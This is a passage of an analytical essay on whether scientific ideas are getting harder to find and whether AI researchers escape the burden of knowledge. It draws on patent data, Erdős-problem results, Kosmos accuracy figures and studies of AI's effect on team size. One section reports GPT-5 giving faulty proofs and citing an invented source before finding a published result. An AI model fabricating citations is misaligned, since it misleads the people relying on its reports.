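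Norms of authorship and citation could explain the AI counts. Graduate students are under more pressure to publish than they used to be, and they can publish more papers by collaborating more. If the number of papers has grown faster than the number of researchers, ideas might even seem to be getting easier to find, though that comparison works only if the average paper contains as much as it used to. Academic norms are a poor explanation for Jones's results, because American law requires a patent to name its actual inventors and a false name can invalidate it. The AI counts therefore add only a little to the evidence from patents, and would be weak evidence on their own.

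### When new theories lighten the load

Gilliam, writing in FreakTakes, calls the burden of knowledge hypothesis "flimsy" from a historical perspective. He defines it as the claim that scientific ideas get significantly harder to find as knowledge progresses, a definition broad enough to include fishing out. History also complicates the narrower claim about learning, because new theories sometimes replace old ones instead of adding to them.

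Astronomy is the favourite example of a better theory reducing what students need to learn. For centuries, astronomers put the earth at the centre and explained the planets' apparent backward movements with extra loops called epicycles. Mastering this system and its accumulated corrections could take a career. Once astronomers accepted that planets move in ellipses around the sun, students could skip nearly all of it. Similarly, chemists today don't train in alchemy.

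Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, had to work through the old earth-centred system and its rivals to show why his own was better. His successors had less to learn. Most later scientific revolutions have discarded much less earlier knowledge than this one did. Students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's because it remains an excellent approximation at ordinary speeds.

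If new theories regularly simplified fields faster than knowledge accumulated, some categories in Jones's data should show shrinking teams or inventors who switch fields more often. Teams grew in every category, and field-switching fell in all but two. Age at first invention fell significantly in only one category, computer peripherals, which had just 42 inventors in the sample. Twenty-five years may be too short to include a major revolution, and broad categories could hide a small one. Still, the data make it unlikely that new theories routinely offset the growing burden of knowledge.

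Tools might lighten the burden of knowledge in a different way, by letting people benefit from what others know. A software developer doesn't need to understand how a factory makes her computer's chips, and a biologist can use an electron microscope that she couldn't build. But the inventors Jones studied had such tools too, and they still became more specialised. Tools probably slowed the growth of the burden without stopping it.

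Another objection is that institutions cause these trends. Cautious reviewers and closed networks of grant-holders could make academic careers start later and stay narrower, even if the frontier were no further away. Jones's data offer some support for this. Teams grew by only 0.005 inventors a year on patents that inventors had not assigned to anyone, compared with 0.039 on patents assigned to American institutions outside government. Yet the trend towards specialisation was stronger among the unassigned patents, whose inventors mostly worked outside such institutions. Institutions may therefore explain part of the growth in teams, but they explain specialisation much less convincingly.

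### What happened when access changed

Trends over decades have several possible causes. To try to avoid this problem, economists have studied events that suddenly changed access to knowledge for some researchers but left others largely unaffected.

Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the West during the Cold War, and many of their results became available only when the Soviet Union collapsed. They were much stronger in some subfields than in others. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis compare subfields of theoretical mathematics that were rich in Soviet work with those that were poor in it. After 1990, teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields, and researchers there became more specialised and increased their citations of Soviet work by more. Email and pressure to publish affected all of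 mathematics, so they largely cancel out of the comparison. This makes it better evidence than the long-run trends are that a larger stock of knowledge leads people to specialise and collaborate.

The study measured how mathematicians organised their work, not how much they discovered. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive afterwards. Soviet mathematicians had emigrated as well as published their results, and the number of jobs and journal pages didn't grow to match. The newly available results gave Western mathematicians more to build on, but also included solutions to problems they might otherwise have solved themselves.

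The First World War cut scientists off from research done on the opposing side, and Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies until well into the 1920s. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. After 1914, the first group's output of papers in top journals and of Nobel-nominated research fell relative to the second's. The decline was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

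If most of the value of access lies in a few outstanding papers, a machine that reads everything would have a much smaller advantage over human researchers than the number of extra papers suggests, because people already tend to know the best work in their own field. The machine might gain more from the best work in other fields, which specialists often miss.

Access can also mean being able to obtain materials. Biological resource centres store cells and microbes, check their identity and supply samples to other laboratories. Agrawal and colleagues cite Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern's study of one such centre as evidence that institutions can widen or restrict access to knowledge. Some collections moved to the centre for reasons that had little to do with their scientific importance. Furman and Stern compared citations to the associated papers before and after the move, using similar papers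 as a control, and found that the move increased citations. Other scientists could already read the papers, but the move let them get reliable samples and build on the work. An automated researcher would need the samples too.

### Why these gains don't reveal the exponent

The war and the resource centre are evidence that access raises research output, but a level effect alone would explain that. A rise in φ would show only in how the gain changed with the stock of knowledge. Suppose that better access raises output by 20 per cent in a field with 1,000 units of knowledge. The same improvement would have the following effect in a field that has 100,000 units but is otherwise identical.

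| Rise in φ from better access | Gain at 1,000 units | Gain at 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (level effect only) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1,100% |

A rise in φ of 0.5, the kind of change that would matter most for long-run growth, should be easy to detect across such a range, but detecting a rise of 0.05 would require a careful study. The three events were not set up to make this comparison, so their results are compatible with every row.

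The break of 1914 comes closest to isolating one part of φ, which is how strongly usable knowledge helps research. Scientists lost access to foreign discoveries, but those discoveries had still been made, so the break didn't increase the number of ideas left to find. If a historian could measure how much usable knowledge each field lost, they could compare that loss with the fall in the field's output to estimate the effect.

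In the access model of Agrawal and colleagues, if θ is zero, halving the knowledge a researcher can use halves her output. If her output actually fell by only 20 per cent, it would be proportional to usable knowledge raised to the power of about 0.3, instead of 1. Raising the access exponent from 0.5 to 1 would then add only about 0.16 to φ, compared with 0.5 in the original model.

### Data that would separate learning costs from harder ideas

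For human researchers, the most useful missing number is v. Universities sometimes widen or narrow required doctoral coursework, and they do so at different times. An economist could estimate how much extra breadth is worth by comparing the later output of students who entered just before and just after such changes. The economist could then estimate b from the patent trends with much less guesswork. The changes would have to affect the breadth of students' training but not its length or quality, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

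Repeated changes in access would provide a different kind of evidence. Journals have opened their archives and libraries have digitised collections at many different times, in fields of very different sizes. If the gain from better access were consistently larger in fields with more to read, and larger still in the same field twenty years later, better access would be raising φ.

A test on machines could hold the researcher constant, which no study of people can do. Two versions of one system would attempt the problems that were open at each of two dates, between which knowledge doubled. One version would be restricted to what a person could have absorbed at each date, and the other could use the whole literature. The numbers below are invented and assume that f is 1.5 and b is 0.5.

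| System | Output at the earlier date | Output at the later date | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to what a person could absorb | 100 | 50 | −1 |
| Whole literature, burden removed | 150 | 106 | −0.5 |
| Whole literature, level effect only | 150 | 75 | −1 |

At the earlier date, the last two rows are identical. If the unrestricted system really can use everything, the fall in its output between the dates gives f. The difference between its φ and the restricted system's φ gives b. Papers from after the test dates would contain some of the answers, so a developer would have to train separate systems on only the literature up to each date. The developer would also have to keep the systems' general ability the same, even though the later ones would be trained on more literature.

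## Whether AI systems can use everything they have read

An automated researcher that has read every paper in a field benefits only from what it can apply. It might find a published result (retrieval), combine known results into something new (recombination), or decide which questions and answers deserve attention (judgement). In the access model of Agrawal and colleagues, better retrieval raises a, and with it φ. Better recombination and judgement mostly raise θ, the power to search combinations, and those gains fade as knowledge grows. A discovery by an automated researcher is therefore evidence about φ only if it would not have made the discovery without its reading.

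### Papers that nobody had put together

In people with Raynaud's disease, cold sets off spasms that cut the blood supply to the fingers. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, proposed fish oil as a treatment after reading two sets of papers that did not cite each other. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes how he did it. Swanson found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then searched papers on blood that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Nobody had concluded from these findings that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

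*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil and then exposed them to cold. After six weeks, the patients on fish oil lasted a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3 minutes at the start. Only patients with the primary form, which is not caused by another illness, benefited. The trial was small, but it supports Swanson's reasoning. In *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Bekhuis (2006) reports that clinical researchers have confirmed much of Swanson's other work, which included a link between magnesium and migraine.

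Published work therefore contained useful connections that no one had used, as the absorption view would predict. Picking them out automatically is harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's and ranked the entries by the number of shared links. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, so a laboratory testing the candidates in order would have tried 1,024 others first. It ranked 1,512th under a statistical measure of how informative the links were.

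Swanson relied on his own sense of which shared terms mattered, and Bekhuis notes that later systems still needed experts to sift their results. A system with complete access to both literatures can list possible connections between them, but someone has to choose which to test. If the list grows with the literature, each discovery could take more tests than the last as systems read more.

### Patel's question

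The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes the question in full. In it, the author recalls joking in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By February 2025 the author was less sure, and Patel had heard no good answers.

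The absorption view does not easily explain why AI systems that have read so much have not produced more new ideas. In Benjamin Jones's model, a researcher who knows ten times as much of her field produces about three times as many ideas if v is 0.5, so a system that had memorised every field should have been unusually productive. Either breadth of knowledge helps less than the model implies, or memorising a text is a poor substitute for learning it.

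### Published answers to open problems

Much of the evidence since then has come from mathematics, partly because proofs are easier to check than cures. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, partly because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved (Quanta Magazine, 2026). When the site listed a problem as open, that meant roughly that a mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one.

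In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. The solutions were already in print, though early reports treated GPT-5 as having solved the problems itself. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how researchers showed GPT-5 a problem's web page and told it to search for a solution even though the page labelled the problem open. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that roughly 700 later works cite, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt. The paper that settles problem 515 uses different vocabulary and never mentions Erdős. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems, and the main argument behind it is in an older paper in German.

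This was retrieval, except for problem 750, where GPT-5 added a short step to connect a neighbouring result to the question. Keyword search can't do this kind of retrieval, and GPT-5's success suggests that people have poor access to the literature even in mathematics, where specialists thought these problems were open for decades after somebody had solved them. The gain may also grow with the size of the literature, which is the condition for raising the value of a. Following 700 citations takes a person about ten times as long as following 70, whereas GPT-5 needed one query.

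A second case from the same paper shows that a model can't always access what it has read. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain error-correcting code needs for a graph with n vertices. It kept answering that the number was about n, and gave faulty proofs and cited an invented post on a question-and-answer site. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that the code needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. They then worked out that this was the exact answer, and later learned that a mathematician named Alon had published it nearly three years earlier, with the same proof GPT-5 had given.

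GPT-5's training data probably included Alon's proof, but GPT-5 first argued for the wrong answer and never named the source. AI systems may therefore reach the limit of what they can apply to a problem long before they run out of text to read. The case also shows that an observer could easily mistake a proof the system retrieved for one it built by combining known ideas.

### From retrieval to new proofs

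In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle turned it into a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no known prior solution. One forum member, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for one and found none.

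*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these early successes as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728 was minor and was solved with known methods, and problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives these counts from a public record of AI contributions that mathematicians kept until the end of June 2026.

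| AI's contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solution with little human help, no comparable published result found | 57 |
| Solution with little human help, comparable result found afterwards | 24 |
| Solution with little human help, building on a result known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant collaboration with people | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |

If no problem falls into both of the first two rows, later searches found a comparable result for 24 of 81 problems, or about 30 per cent. The true share may be higher, since searches can miss earlier results. The record includes partial and incorrect solutions and leaves out failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

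Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia system on 700 problems listed as open. It addressed 13, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to be new. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay on AI and scientific institutions, adds that 68.5 per cent of the 200 candidate solutions the researchers analysed were fundamentally flawed. Many of the rest were technically correct but missed the point of the question. So Aletheia retrieved more answers than it created, and experts had to pick out the good ones.

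In early 2026, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, told Patel that wholly AI-driven solutions had stopped appearing after about a month. They later started appearing again. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, got a solution to a 60-year-old problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem and the subject of many papers. The AI couldn't have retrieved that result, because no solution existed.

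### Problems chosen in advance

Tao complained about this field in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to fix this by choosing the problems first. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, the most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems. Each AI system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The systems had no internet access but had a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

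GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. All five had the same library and had presumably read most of it in training, so access to papers doesn't explain the difference. Astra could evidently do more with the same literature, which looks more like a rise in θ than a rise in a. The evidence is thin because two successes could partly reflect luck, although Astra solved both conjectures again every time the researchers repeated the attempt.

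An earlier test on conjectures about number sequences found no difference in accuracy between agents with and without the library. This might mean that reading isn't what limits these systems. It might equally mean that they had already absorbed the papers, so having the library didn't help.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra repeatedly with larger budgets. It resolved three more conjectures, including one that Erdős first considered in 1931. All the attempts cost over 220,000 dollars, or about 44,000 dollars for each of the five conjectures, compared with about 10,000 dollars each in the original run. Some of that money went to solving the same problems again. But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. In a fixed set of problems, the easiest are solved first and the rest cost more, even for a system that has read nearly everything. This is a small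 example of fishing out, although a better system could presumably solve more.

AI systems do far better on problems that people have already solved than on open ones. For the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, produced acceptable proofs for nine and GPT-6 Astra for seven. The answers were not in the literature, so the systems must have recombined known methods. But people had already made most of the judgements by choosing questions that they knew had proofs of at most twelve pages.

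Adamczewski and Bloom note that most solutions to open problems rearrange existing ideas, and that experts may take a long time to decide which contain a significant new idea. They also cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. It withdrew three others because they shared an error. A month earlier, it had claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving it, called the problem "apparently" settled. These results largely answer Patel's question for mathematics, but his own example was a medical cure, for which the evidence is weaker.

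### Reading, analysing and interpreting

Kosmos, a system from FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, searches the literature, analyses data and writes up its findings. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites figures from the Kosmos paper, for which scientists checked statements from the system's reports. They found that 85 per cent of the statements about data analysis were accurate, as were 82 per cent of those about the literature and 57.9 per cent of those that interpreted the results. The first figure mostly reflects competent analysis, and the second mostly reflects retrieval. The third reflects both recombination and judgement, because interpretation means combining several results and deciding what they mean.

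The low figure for interpretation, often taken as a sign of weak judgement, might also reflect sound interpretations of wrong inputs. If each interpretation rests on one statement from the literature and one from data analysis, and errors are independent, both inputs would be right 70 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.85). To reach 57.9 per cent overall, Kosmos would have to interpret correct inputs correctly about 83 per cent of the time, which is close to the accuracy of its statements from the literature. If interpretations rest on more inputs, the implied judgement is better still. Checking interpretations only where the inputs were correct would measure its judgement directly.

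A reading error rate of 18 per cent would have only a level effect if it stayed the same as the literature grew, but it would lower *a* if it rose as conflicting and outdated papers accumulated.

In 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose hypotheses for biologists. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist also suggests experiments and analyses data. FutureHouse's Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In the essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a sceptic accepts that both systems did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months.

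Robin's proposal resembles Swanson's. Robin derived a possible treatment from published findings, and people then tested it in a laboratory. This recombination shows that a machine can make the kind of connection Patel had in mind. It is less clear how well Robin ranked its candidates. One reader of the essay pointed out that Robin's developers assessed the ranking by its consistency and its agreement with experts' preferences, which doesn't show whether highly ranked candidates work more often. The reader suggested testing a few low-ranked candidates in the same experiments. If they did as well as the top ones, the ranking would add nothing.

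Even excellent hypotheses might not speed research up much. The essay supposes that reading and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time. A system that did both 100 times faster would shorten the project by just under 5 per cent, which is a small level effect. If better reading also led scientists to better experiments, the gain could be far larger, as Swanson's example suggests.

Much AI research happens on computers and many of its papers are free to read, so it might suit AI systems better than other fields do. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, but they were clearly able to apply known methods. They seem to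 have lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question and what the outcomes showed. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to please. Still, neither result was accepted, even though the agents had probably read as much about AI as any human researcher.

### What nobody writes down

An AI system that had read every paper would still miss whatever researchers never published. Scientists seldom write up failed experiments, and companies don't publish many of their results. Some laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Robin proposed testing its candidates on fresh retinal cells and natural debris from the eye's light-sensing cells. The laboratory knew what it had in its freezers, so it could choose to use beads and a standard cell line instead, which were quicker and easier to obtain.

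The gap between what researchers know and what they write down affects φ only if the written share changes as knowledge grows. If researchers always write down 60 per cent of what they know, a machine that has read everything uses 0.6 × A, which is a level effect and leaves φ unchanged. If written knowledge grows only as A^0.9, the written share keeps shrinking, and the machine's access exponent could never exceed 0.9, however well it read. More research inside private companies would lower the exponent, and rules that make scientists share their data would raise it. Nobody seems to have measured this exponent.

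Records of failures are especially useful to a machine that searches combinations. In Charles Jones's model of recipes, researchers have to reject most combinations untried, which is hard without knowing what has already failed. A literature of successes shows which combinations worked but gives few reasons to reject the others. OpenAI's October release has the same limitation. The company published a selection of its model's output, so outsiders can't learn from the catalogue which approaches failed.

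Machines could narrow this gap because they can record everything they try. *From Solvers to Research* describes TheoremDB, a shared database of the steps automated systems attempt in a proof, with their outcomes and costs. Later systems can check these records to avoid repeating failed steps. If automated researchers shared such records widely, they would put more of what they know in writing than human researchers ever have, and ψ, the help that past evaluations give to later ones, could rise.

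### A test of how the gain changes

None of these studies varied the amount of literature, so none can distinguish an exponent effect from a level effect. The easiest way to vary it would be to give a trained model newer papers. But if research output rose with the square root of usable knowledge, a year's growth of 8 or 9 per cent in the literature would raise output by only about 4 per cent. A benchmark on which the best system solves two problems out of 68 can't detect a difference that small.

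Bekhuis suggested testing systems like Swanson's by hiding every paper published after some date and seeing whether the system could find connections that researchers later confirmed. Repeating the test at several dates could measure how many candidates a laboratory would have to try before it reached the confirmed one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the literature grows tenfold between dates.

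| Papers available | Candidates tested, human search | Machine with a level effect | Machine with an exponent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 32 | 18 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |

The first machine keeps its tenfold advantage over people. The second machine's advantage grows to about thirtyfold, because its list of candidates lengthens more slowly. If only the number of tests limits research, this is equivalent to raising φ by 0.25.

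Testing each date would again require a separate system trained only on earlier papers. The test would also count only the connections that people later checked, so a system would get no credit for good ones that nobody had tried. To correct for this, a laboratory could test a random sample of the system's other suggestions, but that would cost far more than looking up published results.

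## Whether scientists who use AI need less specialisation and smaller teams

Training separate systems on the literature up to successive dates would be expensive. But many scientists already use AI tools, and their papers show who their co-authors were and which fields they worked in. If researchers specialise because learning takes so much time and effort, and AI reduces both, scientists who use AI should work across a wider range of topics and need fewer specialist co-authors.

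### What easier learning should do to teams

Suppose that four researchers in Benjamin Jones's model have each mastered a quarter of the circle of knowledge, and that an AI tool cuts the effort of learning by three quarters. If effort rises with the square of the amount learned, as in the earlier example, each researcher can then learn twice as much with the same effort and needs only one partner. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of AI in 4.8 million publications, similarly suggests that generative AI could lighten the burden of knowledge and reverse the long trends towards larger teams and researchers making their first innovations later.

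Teams could also shrink for other reasons. A team may no longer include a statistician because software now runs the regressions, even if none of the remaining members has learned statistics. The table shows what different kinds of help from AI would do.

| What AI does for scientists | Authors per paper | Range of each scientist's work |
|---|---|---|
| Makes other fields easier to learn | Fewer | Wider |
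| Does routine work that co-authors used to do | Fewer | Much the same |
| Makes research cheaper to carry out, so laboratories take on more | More, at least at first | Much the same |
| Improves the writing | Slightly fewer, or no change | Much the same |

Even a clear fall in team size would not establish that φ had risen. Teams on American patents grew by about 1.25 per cent a year in Jones's data. If AI doubled everyone's breadth once and changed nothing else, teams would halve, then grow at the old rate and regain their former size after about 55 years. This would be a level effect, whereas a rise in φ would mean slower growth in team size from then on. The data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cover only a few years, and more scientists took up AI in each of them, so a one-off fall would be spread over those years and look much like slower growth.

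### Papers with fewer authors

*This Time Is Different* covers publications from 1950 to 2024 and compares generative AI with two earlier waves, deep learning and natural language processing. It identifies AI papers by the terms in their titles and abstracts, and separates those that name a ready-made generative tool, such as ChatGPT, from those that name an algorithm. The 16,674 tool papers had 3.05 authors on average, compared with 4.32 for the 84,367 algorithm papers. An author affiliated with computer science appeared on 19.8 per cent of the tool papers and 37.6 per cent of the algorithm papers.

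Both groups consist of AI papers, so the gap doesn't show how scientists who use AI compare with those who don't. Many papers that name ChatGPT are about ChatGPT itself, and a scientist who used it only to read up on another field probably wouldn't mention it in the abstract. The result is good evidence that using a ready-made tool takes fewer computer scientists than using an algorithm, but only weak evidence about the burden of knowledge.

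In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each article's text a language model had substantially modified. Their sample was 144,930 articles with at least two authors, published in PLoS and Nature journals between 2020 and 2025. They then matched articles published after ChatGPT's release that had high estimates with low-estimate articles from the same journal and discipline. The high-estimate articles had 6.13 authors on average and the low-estimate articles 6.39, a difference of 4 per cent. The gap was about as large in the Nature journals alone, but it was not statistically significant there.

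The threshold for a high score may explain the weaker Nature result. It was set so that 5 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT exceeded it. After ChatGPT's release, 24 per cent of PLoS articles exceeded it, but only 11 per cent of Nature articles did. Up to a fifth of the high-scoring PLoS articles, and nearly half of those in Nature journals, might therefore have scored high because of ordinary prose or older software, which would hide part of any real difference. The sample also leaves out single-author papers, so it misses anyone who stopped needing co-authors.

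The study of 41.3 million papers that Agrawal and colleagues cite is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise natural science papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957. These papers had on average 1.33 fewer authors than the rest, or 19 per cent fewer. Junior scientists, defined as those who had not yet led a project, made up about two-thirds of the difference. They mostly run experiments and analyse data, so AI seems to have replaced labour more than expertise. Teams may also be smaller because researchers choose AI for projects that use existing data and would have needed fewer people anyway.

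Average team size can rise even as more people publish alone, if large teams keep growing. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, therefore tracked the share of single-author papers in 26 fields, using a database of more than 300 million works. The share had been falling for decades. After ChatGPT's release, the decline slowed or reversed in 23 of the fields, but the share began to rise in only 11.

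The trend changed by about 1.7 percentage points a year in mathematics, psychology and computer science, and hardly at all in chemistry and physics, where people have to run the instruments. Engineering had the largest change, at 2.5 points a year, but this fell to 0.65 when only journals that the database covered throughout were counted. The shift also occurred among authors who had never published alone.

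*Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) reports that the share of single-author papers on the preprint server arXiv kept falling until 2024, then rose in 2025 and early 2026. This does not necessarily contradict Matsui, who dates when the decline slowed, which can be well before the share first rises. Neither study has data on which authors used AI, so both show only that the timing is consistent with an effect of AI.

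### Cheaper research and larger teams

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, found that research proposals involving AI had larger teams, covered more kinds of task and devoted more of their budgets to people. They studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected, and used keywords and a language model to identify the ones that involved AI. The AI projects had modestly better scientific results, mostly because the best of them did better.

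This seems to contradict Hao and colleagues, who also studied research that uses AI as a method. But a proposal covers a whole project, which may lead to several papers, so a project can have a larger team even if each paper has fewer authors. A project that adds AI may also need someone who understands AI, which in Jones's terms widens the circle of knowledge the team must cover.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, offers a model in which the same technology first enlarges teams and then shrinks them. A laboratory has one leader, whose attention is limited, and members who carry out the work. AI gradually takes over the members' tasks at a tenth of the cost. Let s be the share of tasks that AI does, so that a unit of work costs 1 − 0.9s of what it used to. At Fourie's benchmark values, the laboratory responds by taking on (1 − 0.9s)^(−2.5) times as much work. People do the remaining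 share, 1 − s, so compared with the start

Number of team members = (1 − s) × (1 − 0.9s)^(−2.5)

| Share of tasks done by AI | Work the laboratory takes on | Team members, excluding the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

In the model, the team grows more than sixfold before it shrinks to the leader alone. Nobody in the model learns anything, so the burden of knowledge does not cause these changes. If people must always do more than about 7 per cent of the tasks, as in most laboratory sciences, the team never shrinks.

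Fourie tested the early part of this curve on 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints. If AI lowers the cost of computational work before that of physical work, computational researchers' teams should grow first. He detected no such difference through December 2025, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. He thinks scientists had barely begun to use the relevant tools. In an early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, 20 per cent regularly used coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, and use began to surge in late December 2025.

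Fourie forecasts that teams in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science will stop growing in early 2027 if scientists adopt AI as fast as it improves, or in mid-2028 if adoption and publication take longer. Together, the 90 per cent intervals for the two dates run from mid-2026 to mid-2029. He derives the dates by converting the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR, into a share of research tasks, and this conversion is the least certain step. If adoption levels off somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent, teams peak in only about half of his simulations. He proposes to check the forecast against records up to the end of 2029, once other evidence confirms that AI does enough of the work.

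Fourie's model does not fit well with the earliest data on single authors. Matsui found that the shift back to solo work was strongest in largely computational fields, at a time when the model predicts that teams in those fields would be growing. Both could still be right if some people work alone while others expand their teams, since a small rise in solo papers would barely change the average that Fourie measured.

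### How widely scientists range

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, tested breadth more directly by following 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields a scientist published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6 per cent above the earlier trend. Over the same period, the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 per cent.

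Zheng and colleagues also compared 244,062 authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with 211,911 whose papers showed almost none. The first group worked in more fields, but it had already done so before 2022, when few of them could have used such tools. People who work in many fields seem more likely to adopt AI. But the gap widened after 2022, even when the researchers compared authors with their own past. That pattern can't easily be explained by AI adoption among people who already worked in many fields, though an author who was about to branch out might have taken up AI to help with that.

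The evidence on co-authors is mixed. The average scientist's collaborators came from 5.2 fields in 2025, compared with the 4.4 implied by the earlier trend, so scientists widened their own range while working with more varied colleagues. But among heavy users of AI writing, an author's breadth depended less on how varied their colleagues were, and the link weakened further after 2022. This is perhaps the closest match to the prediction that AI can stand in for specialists.

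But AI may have helped these scientists write rather than learn. Breadth rose most among scientists from non-English-speaking low- and middle-income countries, who probably gain the most from help with English. A biologist who already understood some engineering might publish in an engineering journal once a language model could polish the text. Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks. So AI-like prose is a reasonable sign that someone uses AI in research, but it doesn't show whether AI helped them learn or only helped them write.

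*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who adopted language models were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were on average 0.38 years newer and had fewer citations. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, people who reached arXiv from Bing opened a more diverse set of papers than those who came from Google.

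This is what better access would look like, and it goes against the worry that AI steers everyone to the same famous papers. It is less clear how much this helps research, because evidence from the First World War suggests that access to the very best work matters most. A language model can also suggest a reference that the author never reads.

Other findings point towards narrower research. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how much of the space equal-sized batches of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less than other papers, and later papers citing the same AI-assisted paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but their work clustered in areas with plenty of data.

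A field can narrow even as each scientist in it works on more topics. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic, and AI then lets each of them study three. If they all choose the same three, each scientist's range triples while the field's falls from ten topics to three. Most of the papers also predate ChatGPT and used techniques such as image recognition, which help scientists analyse data but do little to help them learn another field.

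Matsui measured individuals and found that, after 2022, the papers of people who wrote alone covered a 23 per cent narrower range than those of people who wrote with others, and had moved no further from the authors' earlier work. The solo papers had also shifted towards computation. This fits the second row of the first table, in which AI does the routine work of co-authors and nobody learns a new field. However, the comparison of range covers only papers from after 2022, so people may always have ranged less widely when writing alone.

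Grant proposals also seem to have become less original. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential American proposals and 131,000 awards, in which AI use was associated with more generic ideas that often resembled earlier projects. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* adds that when the same scientist wrote several proposals, the ones written with more help from AI were less novel.

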